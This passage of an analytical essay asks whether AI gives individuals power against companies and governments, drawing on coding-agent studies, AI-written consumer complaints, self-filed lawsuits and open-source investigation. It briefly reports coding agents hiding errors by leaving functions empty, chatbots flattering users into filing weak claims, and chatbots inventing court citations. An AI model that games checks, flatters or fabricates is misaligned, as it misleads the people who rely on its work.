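But Sumner is an unusual example of an individual, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. This also gives him an interest in the story, as he discloses. He used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, which Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, compares with a year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier US company. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Orosz adds that such a project needs an engineer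 who knows the code very well and a set of tests so thorough that passing them means the program works. Bun's tests make more than a million checks. A stranger with the same model and $165,000 would have lacked that knowledge and, for most programs, would also have lacked such tests.

The port also suggests that Karpathy's condition no longer holds for programming. In 2025 he wrote that an extra dollar could not buy better performance, reliability or autonomy. Sumner paid for more reliable code by having three agents check and correct the work of each agent that wrote it. In a comment that Willison quoted, Karpathy has since said that coding agents "basically didn't work" before December 2025 and basically work now. His description of a tool too shallow to help specialists much is therefore out of date for programming.

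A large company can also employ many people like Sumner. Anthropic reports in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that its developers, working individually, moved ten code packages to different programming languages within a month.

### Novices and experts

Early studies suggested that AI narrows the gap between less and more skilled workers. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) summarises three of the best known. With an AI assistant, the least skilled fifth of customer support staff solved 35% more problems in the same time, while the most skilled fifth gained almost nothing. In a writing experiment, ChatGPT reduced the spread in quality by roughly 40%. Programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished a task 56% faster, and the less experienced gained more. All three studies tested tools that are now several generations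 old.

Later results are mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower, and a coding study in which experienced people got most of the benefit. In the paper's own data from one software company, junior, senior and staff engineers gained similar amounts. Managers gained the most, perhaps because AI let people who had almost stopped programming start again.

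One explanation for the mixed results is that newer tools require more judgement from their users. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) argues that AI gives the advantage to people who can direct it and can evaluate and verify its answers. A novice can accept a suggested sentence in a reply to a customer without much risk, but Sumner had to notice, among a million new lines of code, when agents were making errors disappear by leaving functions empty.

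Even the early results did not show whether AI helps individuals against institutions, because the novices in the customer-support study worked for a company. If they solved 35% more problems, the company could raise their pay, hire fewer of them, or keep the gains, and the study did not measure which it did. AI could make employees more equal to one another while making their employer much stronger.

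### More code, few more users

He and colleagues studied what happened after the company's chief technology officer told its engineers, in June 2025, to use AI to double their output within twelve months. They measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting, and collected 196,212 of them from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly doubled its output.

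It is less certain how much of this was caused by AI, since developers chose when to start using it and how much. He and colleagues compare each developer's output before and after starting, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter comparisons suggest average gains of only about 14% and 18%, and the second is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, though the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Individual code changes became larger over the period, which is evidence against developers simply cutting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

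The company had unusually good conditions, including no limit on what developers could spend on AI. Spending on its main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. People had twice as many changes to review. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and much of that review became approval without comment. The share of changes reversed because they were faulty did not rise, but that measure misses many defects.

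In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured both the code developers wrote and the software they released. They used public records and Microsoft's internal data on more than 100,000 developers, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Those who used all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases.

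Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that follows the writing of code, such as reviewing it and deciding what to launch. They estimate that human work and AI's output substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. To see how strong a limit this is, take a single stage of production in which the two matter equally:

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

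The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Multiplying the code by 2.8, which is what an increase of 180% means, raises output to about 1.24. An infinite amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. (Their full model has several such stages, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not their estimates.)

The results after release matter more for individuals. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Since mid-2025, developers have published more new apps on three of them, with little change on the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps fails to find even a modest audience. AI has made it much easier to write an app, a step that used to stop many people, but it has not made it easier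 to get customers. An established company can show its new app to the customers it already has.

Producing more with AI does not necessarily give anyone more power over others. If every job applicant sends a better letter, employers still hire the same number of people. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) suggests that something similar happens in crowded occupations, where AI raises the amount of work employers expect and people must work harder just to keep their position. An individual gains power when the extra output changes what she can refuse, demand or do without, as when a developer no longer needs an employer. A developer who makes twice as many code changes for the same salary may have gained no power.

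### Where the value goes

Chen and Meng offer a theory of why AI could make workers more equal but society less equal. They assume that AI produces a draft of the same quality for everyone, and that each worker adds value to it in proportion to skill. Suppose two workers produce 2 and 8 units without AI, and the draft is worth 6. With AI they produce 8 and 14, so the better worker produces 1.75 times as much as the other, down from four times. The same kind of addition helped the tenant in the contest model.

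If skill makes less difference, employers have less reason to pay for it. Chen and Meng argue that value then moves to complementary assets that AI cannot copy, such as private data, computing power, distribution networks and the routines that make an organisation work. Far fewer people own these assets than have skills. A translator and a publisher may use the same AI, but only the publisher owns a catalogue and has contracts with bookshops.

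In their model, whether inequality rises overall depends on two main things. The first is whether AI is a commodity that many suppliers sell in much the same form, or a proprietary technology that gives its owners an advantage. The second is how assets and profits are divided, including how much profit firms share with their workers. They fitted the model to six figures, but one of these was the change in inequality itself, which largely determined the direction of the result. They say they have identified a mechanism but have not established whether inequality will rise. Their account of the early studies also fits tasks like drafting better than tasks like designing a large system, where AI may amplify existing skill.

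The theory implies that differential empowerment requires more than cheap access to AI. Helping people get the data, customers or legal standing they lack might do more for them than a better model would. AI may also be weakening some small firms. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Some of the suppliers that lost those sales were probably small firms whose main asset was knowing how to write the software.

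### One agent against a thousand

So far the comparison has assumed that both sides use AI in similar amounts. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that agents create a new kind of inequality because people can delegate whole tasks to them, and because one person's agent may have to compete directly with another's. They distinguish three ways in which users can be unequal:

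- Availability is whether someone can use a working agent at all. Access to a chatbot does not guarantee this, because an agent also needs software that connects it to other systems, and someone who can set it up.
- Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed and reliability, the tools and databases it can reach, and its disposition. An aggressive agent may be good at negotiating and bad at answering complaints.
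- Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once.

The differences compound, so someone with many good agents has a much larger advantage than someone with many poor ones or a single good one. The user's own skill also matters. *Agentic Inequality* is conceptual and has no measurements of its own, but the Bun port illustrates all three differences. Sumner had a model that the public could not yet use, though he later lost access to it for a time when the US government imposed export controls on Fable. He paid for quality by having agents check each other's work, and he ran 64 agents.

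His bill also allows a rough estimate of the price per agent. If 64 agents ran for all 11 days at a total cost of $165,000, each cost about $234 a day, or just under $10 an hour. The price per agent was higher if fewer than 64 ran for part of that time. Simpler work or a cheaper model would cost much less.

| Use | Cost at the Bun port's rate |
|---|---|
| One agent for a three-hour evening | $29 |
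| One agent day and night for a year | $86,000 |
| 1,000 agents day and night for a year | $86 million |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could run the thousand agents for less than 1% of that revenue. Someone earning $60,000 a year could not afford to run even one all year, though most people, including most professionals, don't need to. The $856 a month that He and colleagues report for the average developer would buy less than four days of one agent at this rate.

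The tenant needs only one evening of good work from an AI agent, and she can afford that. Her landlord has a thousand agents, but if it also has ten thousand leases, that is a tenth of an agent for each, so for a few hours she may have more AI working on her deposit than the company does. Sharp and colleagues mention another reason for hope. Better agents may bring diminishing returns on many tasks, so falling prices could give everyone an agent that is good enough.

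The company can regain its advantage in two ways. It can move its agents from the disputes it expects to settle easily to the ones that matter most. It can also reuse its work. An analysis of which arguments persuade tenants to give up costs the same whether the company uses it for one lease or ten thousand, while a tenant has only one lease to justify the expense. The agents' capability also matters when the two sides' agents negotiate directly. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which a more capable corporate agent consistently got better deals from a weaker consumer agent.

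### An adoption lag, with some exceptions

Much of the advantage that Karpathy saw for individuals in 2025 seems to have arisen because large companies were slower to benefit from AI. Large companies are now adopting agents faster than small ones, and they can work on the obstacles that slow them. Eastwood's article on research by Demirer and colleagues, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, recommends smaller teams and moving people to the stages where work piles up. Old software is harder to deal with. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, which could be due to chance. However, Sumner used agents to replace the code that was holding his team back, and other companies with good tests can do the same.

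The lag could still last for years in organisations where a mistake is expensive or the law requires a person to decide. That would give individuals time to acquire their own skills and customers, which Drago and Laine hope will result from wide diffusion. But relying on competitors to stay badly organised would be risky.

The advantage that comes from breadth has a better chance of lasting. A person who could never afford a lawyer, an accountant and a programmer benefits from an adequate substitute for all three, even if a company has better ones. She benefits most when the task has a natural end, such as understanding a lease, and when she already has whatever else she needs. She benefits much less in a contest where each side can keep improving its effort, or in a market where everyone else has received the same help. The advantage also depends on AI companies continuing to sell ordinary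 customers a model close to the best, which Anthropic did not do with Fable during the weeks of the Bun port.

Small disputes may be a partial exception, even in a contest. A company that has to pay an employee to read the tenant's letter may find it cheaper to return a few hundred dollars than to argue, even though it would probably win. She loses that advantage once the company's own AI agents can read and answer such letters for a few dollars each.

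## Complaints, insurance appeals and lawsuits written with AI

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, keeps a public record of disputes much like the tenant's. People can complain to it about a bank, a debt collector or a credit bureau (a company that records how reliably people repay their debts). The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company and publishes whether the company paid money, offered other relief such as correcting a credit report, or only explained why it would do neither. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, used more than 1.1 million of these complaints, from March 2015 to March 2024, to study whether people do better when AI helps them write.

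### Better letters

The CFPB doesn't ask people whether they used AI, so Shin and colleagues ran every complaint through a commercial detector. They counted complaints that scored at least 99% as AI-written and those that scored 5% or less as human-written, and excluded the rest when they compared results. Almost no complaints reached 99% before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which suggests that false alarms were rare. By March 2024, 9.8% did, and the detector probably missed many others, since *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives an estimate of 15.3% as early as August 2023.

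After ChatGPT's release, companies granted some form of relief for 49.3% of the AI-written complaints and 39.9% of the human-written ones. The writing may not have caused any of this gap, because the people who used ChatGPT in 2023 may have been more educated than the other complainants or had different problems.

To deal with this, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables, which affect whether people use AI but should not affect the outcome in any other way. They used the share of households in the complainant's postal area with internet access and the share of residents there who speak a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use. Using these variables and adjusting for the type of problem, local income and education, and what the complaint was about, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

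So some of the original gap came from differences between the two groups, such as the kinds of problems they had. But because of other, unmeasured differences, people who chose AI seemed slightly less likely than similar people to get relief without it, which is why Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer".

The estimate is valid only if the two local features had no other influence on relief. Shin and colleagues checked this with 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found that neither feature predicted relief. This supports the assumption, but the check would miss a new influence that arrived at about the same time as ChatGPT, such as firms that file complaints for a fee starting to look for customers in the same areas. AI may also have attracted people who would never have complained without it, and their cases may have been unusual.

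Three experiments avoid these problems. In one, Shin and colleagues had ChatGPT edit 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. They asked 301 people to imagine handling the complaints and to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money. The edited versions scored 0.31 points higher. People who had worked in finance gave almost the same result, 0.32. In a pilot study, complaints that had won money scored about 0.53 points higher than complaints that had not, so the effect of editing was substantial. However, the effect was only 0.17 points in the experiment that kept the edited and original versions equally long, and the participants were not spending a real employer's money.

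Two customers with the same facts should get the same answer, so it is a little worrying that editing a complaint helps at all. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether companies treat such customers alike, and that the CFPB build AI writing help into its own complaint form.

### Most people never appeal

Better wording can only help people who appeal, and few Americans appeal when their health insurer denies a claim. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. In 2024, insurers denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or about 85 million claims. Customers appealed at least 263,000 of these denials, roughly 3 in every 1,000. Insurers decide these first appeals themselves, and they upheld 66% of the denials that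 customers appealed.

This is why making appeals easier to write could matter more than making them better written. Suppose AI only improved the letters of people who already appeal, and raised their success rate by ten percentage points, which is more than Shin and colleagues estimated for financial complaints. Or suppose AI made appealing so easy that ten times as many people did it, but with weaker cases, so that the success rate fell by half.

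| | Appeals | Success rate | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 263,000 | 34% | 89,000 |
| Better letters | 263,000 | 44% | 116,000 |
| Ten times as many appeals | 2,630,000 | 17% | 447,000 |

Even in the last row, customers would appeal only about 3% of denials. The numbers in the lower two rows are invented, but the additional appeals would be useless only if the success rate fell very sharply.

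The reasons insurers give for denials also suggest that patients rarely need a brilliant argument. Only 5% of the reasons concerned medical necessity, where a skilful argument would presumably help most. Another 25% were administrative, such as missing information or a duplicate claim, and an AI assistant could find the error and prepare a corrected form. Excluded services accounted for 13%, and no letter will get an insurer to pay for something the policy clearly excludes. The largest category, at 36%, was "other". Some denials cost the patient nothing, because the insurer pays after the doctor files a new claim.

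Many people don't know that they can appeal outside the insurer after losing the first appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. When insurers upheld a denial, customers filed an external appeal only about 4% of the time. An assistant could be very useful just by telling people about this option, because someone other than the insurer then reviews the decision.

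KFF's figures don't separate appeals written with AI from the rest, so they show how much room there is for improvement but not how much AI has helped. A company that sells AI-written appeals could publish its customers' success rate, but that would exaggerate the benefit if people with strong cases were more likely to sign up. A fair test would offer the service to a random half of patients with denied claims and compare how many in each half eventually got their claims paid.

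Insurers can use AI as well. KFF mentions tools that may prevent the administrative errors that cause some improper denials, and others that predict whether an insurer will pay a claim. Automated review could correct an honest mistake within minutes. Like the landlord's AI agents, it would also make small claims cheaper to contest.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

The number of people representing themselves ("pro se") in the federal courts has already risen sharply. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases from 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards, including 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. Their share had been almost flat for years, then began to climb by about three percentage points a year, as one would expect if a new tool were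 gradually spreading.

Prisoners are a useful comparison group because they presumably have much less access to AI. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compared prisoners' petitions with other civil cases in 89 federal districts. By 2025, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more in the other cases, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for an earlier trend. Something other than AI could have affected only people outside prison, but the timing and the comparison together make AI a plausible cause of much of the increase. Zhang, Esposito and Yang all work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI.

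Zhang and colleagues also explain why cheaper drafting would bring in new cases. Someone who would not hire a lawyer will sue on her own if

chance of success × value of the claim > cost of drafting

Suppose someone has a 5% chance of winning $10,000 in a lawsuit, so the claim is worth $500 to her on average. If writing the complaint takes effort she values at $1,000, she won't sue. If AI reduces that effort to the equivalent of $300, she will sue, and so will someone with only a 4% chance. The average success rate can therefore fall because more weak cases are filed, even if AI doesn't harm any case.

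In this model, cheaper drafting can also lead people to represent themselves instead of using a lawyer. There is little sign of that so far. Cohen-Sasson found that between the two periods, cases by self-represented plaintiffs rose from an average of 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while cases by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by only 3.2%. Most of the additional cases therefore seem to be ones that nobody would have filed before.

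To find out how AI-written cases turn out, Cohen-Sasson looked at 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, mostly ones written freely rather than on a court's standard form. He looked for three features common in AI text: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and words that chatbots overuse. After subtracting the share of complaints that already looked like this before ChatGPT, he estimated that 13.9% of the freely written complaints showed signs of AI.

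Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with signs of AI and 53.6% of the others. Among cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4% of those with signs of AI and 8.4% of the rest, but the first figure represents 3 wins in 47 cases, too few to establish a difference. Cohen-Sasson could count only cases that had already ended, so quick dismissals are overrepresented. The win rates also leave out settlements, which may be all that many plaintiffs hope for. If more people sue and their chance of winning stays the same, the number who win will still rise.

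The higher dismissal rate fits the idea that people file weaker cases when drafting is easier. Cohen-Sasson suggests two other explanations. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so they may persuade someone that a hopeless claim is strong. They are also better at making a complaint look legal than at setting out the specific facts that federal judges require to find a claim plausible. The complaints with signs of AI had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others.

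Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, so counting citations doesn't show whether the cited cases exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since built a public database of court cases involving such inventions. People who represent themselves have no professional licence to lose, but a judge can fine them too or throw out their case. It is also hard for them to notice invented cases, because checking a citation takes some of the legal knowledge they were using AI to replace.

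AI drafting also helps vexatious litigants, who sue repeatedly without good grounds. Someone who sues to harass doesn't need to win, because the other side may have to pay a lawyer anyway. But these litigants do not seem to account for most of the increase. Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of the complaints with signs of AI came from plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in his sample, compared with 70.2% of the others. Nearly half of the cases with signs of AI also ended before the defendant had formally answered, which spares some defendants part of the expense but leaves more of the work to the courts.

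The newcomers are not especially poor, either. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fees were waived because they couldn't afford them fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. AI therefore looks like less of an equalizer in court than in the CFPB complaints. But most Americans who go to court without a lawyer do so in state courts, and many of them are defendants, whom neither group of researchers studied.

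### When everyone complains

Shin and colleagues' data end in March 2024, before most of the growth in complaints. American Banker's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* reports that the CFPB received 1.6 million complaints in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, states that 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reporting.

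PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* quotes the CFPB's explanation for the surge in complaints, including AI tools that act on a person's behalf, influencers who urge followers to complain, and credit repair firms, which promise to improve customers' credit records. An expert cited in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* says these firms often use automated systems to dispute every negative item on a report, hoping the credit bureau will remove accurate items along with the wrong ones.

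The tenant had the same advantage when the company found it cheaper to return her deposit than to read her letter. This advantage doesn't depend on the complaint being true. If a credit bureau deletes a real debt from a borrower's report to avoid investigating, the borrower gains and the next lender may lose money. Shin and colleagues would have counted that deletion as a success, because the CFPB's data record whether a company granted relief but not whether the customer deserved it.

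Nobody seems to know how many of the complaints are false. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the CFPB has described its system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims". But the industry also criticizes the CFPB for not verifying complaints, and without verification it is hard to see how the agency could estimate the share that are false. The agency also has its own reason to want fewer complaints, since it has proposed cutting the team that handles them by 40% from its early 2025 level.

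The volume of relief gives a rough idea of whether the early gain has lasted. The three large credit bureaus closed more than 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). That is an increase of about 60%, while total complaints rose by more than 100%. Relief should have roughly doubled if the bureaus had applied an unchanged standard to the same mix of cases, and should not have risen at all if they had granted only a fixed amount. The actual increase falls between the two, which suggests that more complaints succeeded but each had a smaller chance.

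This comparison is crude. Many complaints were duplicates, and Orrick (2026) later noted that, according to the CFPB, the bureaus had not reported their responses uniformly. That is also a reason for some caution about the 6.9 points that Shin and colleagues found.

How much of the gain a person keeps once others also use AI depends on where it came from. If her complaint did well because it looked more professional than the others, she loses that advantage once every complaint looks professional, just as multiplying both sides' analysis left the tenant's chance unchanged in the contest model. But if the company previously could not understand what had gone wrong, a clear letter still helps her when everyone else's is clear too. People who struggle to write in English may therefore keep more of the gain than people who already wrote well.

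### Filters and new rules

In June 2026, the CFPB announced changes that make complaining harder. The law firm Orrick lists a login that requires a second proof of identity, plans to check addresses, and a notice that people must first dispute an error directly with the credit bureau. The financial industry had asked for several such measures. Another law firm, Cooley, notes in *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* that one new notice largely followed wording a trade group had proposed.

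These measures differ a lot in whom they hurt. A second proof of identity takes most people a minute or two but is a real obstacle for a firm that files thousands of complaints in other people's names. It also applies whether or not the person used AI to write the complaint. Requiring people to go to the credit bureau first delays everybody, including someone who needs a correction before a mortgage application. Another expert quoted by National Mortgage News is concerned that even small hurdles may stop people who have trouble with online forms.

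Rejecting complaints because they sound like AI would be the worst way to filter them. Shin and colleagues point out that the people who use AI would otherwise be less likely to get relief, so this filter would hurt them most. It would do little to stop a credit repair firm, which could easily instruct its software to write like an annoyed customer. The CFPB could combine identity checks with the writing help that Shin and colleagues recommend.

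Courts have fewer options, because they can't turn away a plaintiff just for filing at a busy time. Cohen-Sasson argues against banning self-represented people from using AI, since judges could hardly enforce the ban consistently and it might stop some people with good claims. He would rather courts trained their staff, set policies for AI-assisted filings and developed better ways to sort them. He worries that anyone can start using a chatbot today, while a court must go through procurement and meet ethical and reliability standards before it can use AI to keep up.

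### Agents that need permission

So far, people have sent the letters themselves, even when AI wrote them. An AI agent could also log in to a company's website, find the bill and dispute it, but only if the company gives it access. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, study what happened to earlier software that promised to act for its users, including ad blockers and spam filters. They argue that companies often decided the outcome through technical standards, without open debate over what users should be allowed to do.

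Google has limited ad blockers in its Chrome browser without banning them. In 2019, it announced new rules for extensions, the small programs that users add to a browser. Under the old rules, an ad blocker could inspect each request that a web page made and cancel it. Under the new ones, it has to give Chrome a list of blocking rules in advance, and Chrome limits how many it will apply. Google defended the change on grounds of security and speed, and the security argument was reasonable because the old rules gave the same broad powers to malicious extensions. But Google is also the largest seller of the advertising that people were blocking. The ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully in Firefox, which kept the old system, so users have to change browsers to avoid the new limits.

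Spam filters are the closer parallel to complaints. Volunteers used to publish lists of computers that sent spam, and people who thought a listing was unfair could challenge it in public. As spam became an industry, large email providers replaced these lists with AI classifiers that they trained on private data. Much less spam reached inboxes, but a small organisation whose messages disappear may now have no way to find out why. A company that filtered complaints this way could answer most customers faster while silently ignoring some people with good cases. Gamba and colleagues admit that their history doesn't show whether spam filtering could have improved without the loss of public control.

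Gamba and colleagues expect the same conflict over the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to other services. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anyone can propose changes to the protocol, but companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic control the foundation's budget and membership rules. Organisations that represent users have no seat on its board and no formal way to challenge a decision. Gamba and colleagues want them to have both, and want outsiders to be able to inspect what an agent did for its user.

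These proposals would not by themselves force an airline or a landlord to deal with an agent. Anyone can already run their own software with the protocol, and an agent can use an ordinary website much as a person does. But the company owns the website and can demand proof that a human is present. It has less freedom when the law requires it to respond, as with complaints that the CFPB forwards. A tenant whose landlord blocks her agent can still have the agent write a letter, then send it herself.

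## Open-source investigation and the exposure of private people

Open-source investigation means using publicly available material, such as social media posts, company records, maps and satellite images, to find out what happened. Outsiders can use it, for example, when an army kills civilians and denies it. Until recently, private individuals could not afford much of this material. The Economist's *The promise of open-source intelligence* noted in 2021 that satellite images, which had cost several thousand dollars twenty years earlier, were often free.

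An AI assistant that can work out where someone photographed a missile launcher can help people investigate armies. It can also help someone find a former partner who has moved away, by working out where the partner photographed their new front door.

### How volunteers traced a missile launcher

On 17 July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Less than four months later, Bellingcat, a group made up mostly of volunteers, published *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014). The report traces the route of a Buk anti-aircraft missile launcher through territory held by pro-Russian separatists on the day of the attack.

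The investigators started with photos and videos people had posted online. They worked out where each photographer had stood, estimated the time from the shadows, and compared the place and time with what residents had written that day. The shadows in a photo from the town of Torez suggested about 12:30 pm, and three people had tweeted about a launcher and its convoy there between 12:07 and 12:26. A later video showed the launcher with at least one missile missing. Russia's defence ministry claimed this video was filmed in a town under Ukrainian control, citing a billboard in the background. Bellingcat found the place in separatist-held Luhansk, where a resident photographed the same billboard.

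To find out where the launcher had come from, the investigators collected 16 videos of a military convoy that drove through Russia towards the Ukrainian border in June. One launcher in the convoy was missing the middle digit of its number. Its markings and the dents along its side matched those of the launcher in Ukraine, and no other launcher they checked was a close match. Number plates in a soldier's social media post linked the convoy to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

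Almost all of this was slow. Kyiv Post described months of gathering, verifying and locating posts. Meanwhile, people were deleting some of the evidence. But the work was easy to share. Four days after the crash, a blogger worked out where a photo of a white smoke trail, possibly from the missile, had been taken, and Bellingcat then checked his answer (Bellingcat, *Is this the Launch Site of the Missile*, 2015).

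Russia had far more analysts than Bellingcat, an advantage that nearly always decides the result in the deposit model. But those analysts could not change where the billboard stood, and anyone who doubted Bellingcat could repeat the check. A small group can therefore win an argument about facts against a much stronger opponent if the evidence is public and the reasoning is easy to follow. Winning the argument does not ensure that anyone is punished. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence.

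Some experimental evidence also suggests that amateurs can do this kind of work well. An article in The Conversation describes a 2018 tournament in which teams spent four weeks on four fictional intelligence problems. On average, teams of ordinary citizens did better than teams of professional analysts. But the article comes from the project that ran the tournament, and fictional problems remove the professionals' main advantage, access to secret information.

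### Searching 36,000 news videos

MH17 investigators could concentrate on a few striking images, but finding out who commanded a unit may require a few seconds from one of thousands of dull news reports. Human Rights Watch's *None Can Run Away*, published in April 2026, investigates killings in Burkina Faso, where a military government is fighting JNIM, an armed group linked to al-Qaeda. It documents 57 incidents between January 2023 and August 2025 in which the army, its allied militias or JNIM killed at least 1,840 civilians in total.

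Commanders may be legally responsible for such killings if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But a villager who survives an attack is unlikely to know which officer was in charge. Human Rights Watch therefore wrote software that collected 36,243 videos from the state broadcaster's YouTube channel and 2,476 posts from ChirpWire, a social media platform that JNIM uses. (The collection ends in April 2025. It begins in September 2022 according to the methodology, but in September 2021 according to an appendix.)

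The software transcribed speech in the videos and text in the images, then kept the items that mentioned fighting or the chain of command. A large language model picked out military operations, units, and the names, ranks and roles of officers. Researchers could then search the results by date, place, unit or name.

The videos totalled thousands of hours. Someone who watched 3,000 hours of them at 40 hours a week would need 75 weeks, and in week 60 would have to recognise an officer's name from a ceremony they had watched in week 3.

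In December 2023, soldiers and militiamen attacked at least 16 villages and hamlets during an operation called Tchéfari 2. The software flagged a news report that named units and places in the operation and gave officers' ranks. Researchers found the report by searching for the date and place, and used it to check witnesses' accounts.

People did the rest of the investigation. Human Rights Watch conducted 450 interviews, 380 of them with victims, witnesses and their relatives, and consulted weapons experts and forensic pathologists. It worked closely with Security Force Monitor (2026), a research group that studies chains of command. The research on the chain of command relied mainly on laws, decrees and official websites, and on news of handover ceremonies to date changes of command. Some gaps remained. For example, a captain became the official commander of one of the battalions in Tchéfari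 2 in November 2022, and sources place him in the post by November 2024, but the researchers could not establish whether he was in command during the killings.

Human Rights Watch concluded that prosecutors should investigate President Ibrahim Traoré, six generals and colonels, and five JNIM leaders. No court has tried any of them for these killings, and Traoré has dismissed such accounts as "fake". A Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline found that a separate conflict database broadly matched one of Human Rights Watch's main findings, that government forces and their allies had killed more than twice as many civilians as Islamist militants. The match supports the interviews more than the software, because the database counts deaths and doesn't show who was in command.

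The appendix about the software gives no error rates. If the language model gave an officer the wrong rank, a researcher would probably notice on opening the video, but nobody would see a relevant report that the filter had discarded. So the software is more reliable for finding evidence than for showing that none exists.

The software did work for Human Rights Watch that might otherwise have required a large staff of researchers. Newswav's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* puts the organization's digital investigation team at eight people. But volunteers with the same software would have had the names of units without the witness interviews, which required translators, travel across five countries and the trust of people who feared reprisals. Existing proposals to fund automated investigation tools for journalists would help most if they also paid for such interviews.

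The government can respond by no longer naming officers on television, though this would weaken the broadcasts as propaganda. Russia would have had a much harder time hiding the evidence in 2014, because it was on the phones of people beside the road.

Other investigators use AI for simpler work. Researchers studying police violence against protesters in Uttara, a district of Dhaka, used software to find copies and near-copies of the same video, according to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Visual Investigations* (2026). Without the software, someone would have to compare the versions by eye.

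### How well AI locates photographs

AI has become much better at working out where a picture was taken, one of Bellingcat's slowest tasks. When Bellingcat tested chatbots in 2023, Microsoft's Bing could imitate an investigator's reasoning about a photo but could not find the location by itself, the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reported. By April 2025, Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, thought the newer models were dramatically better. In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted, he compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, since the work goes faster but the cook still has to check the result.

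Georgia Tech researchers had AI models compete with a team of expert players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess the location of street photos. The team, which included the reigning world champion, scored 96%, and the best model scored 90% (Georgia Tech, 2026). Ordinary people do much worse than these experts. *GeoAgent* (2026) is a test in which the model can move through street imagery before it guesses. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right city 50.1% of the time, and half of its guesses were within 5 km. People named the right city 7.1% of the time, with a median error of 996 km. So AI helps untrained people, whether journalists or stalkers, much more than it helps experts.

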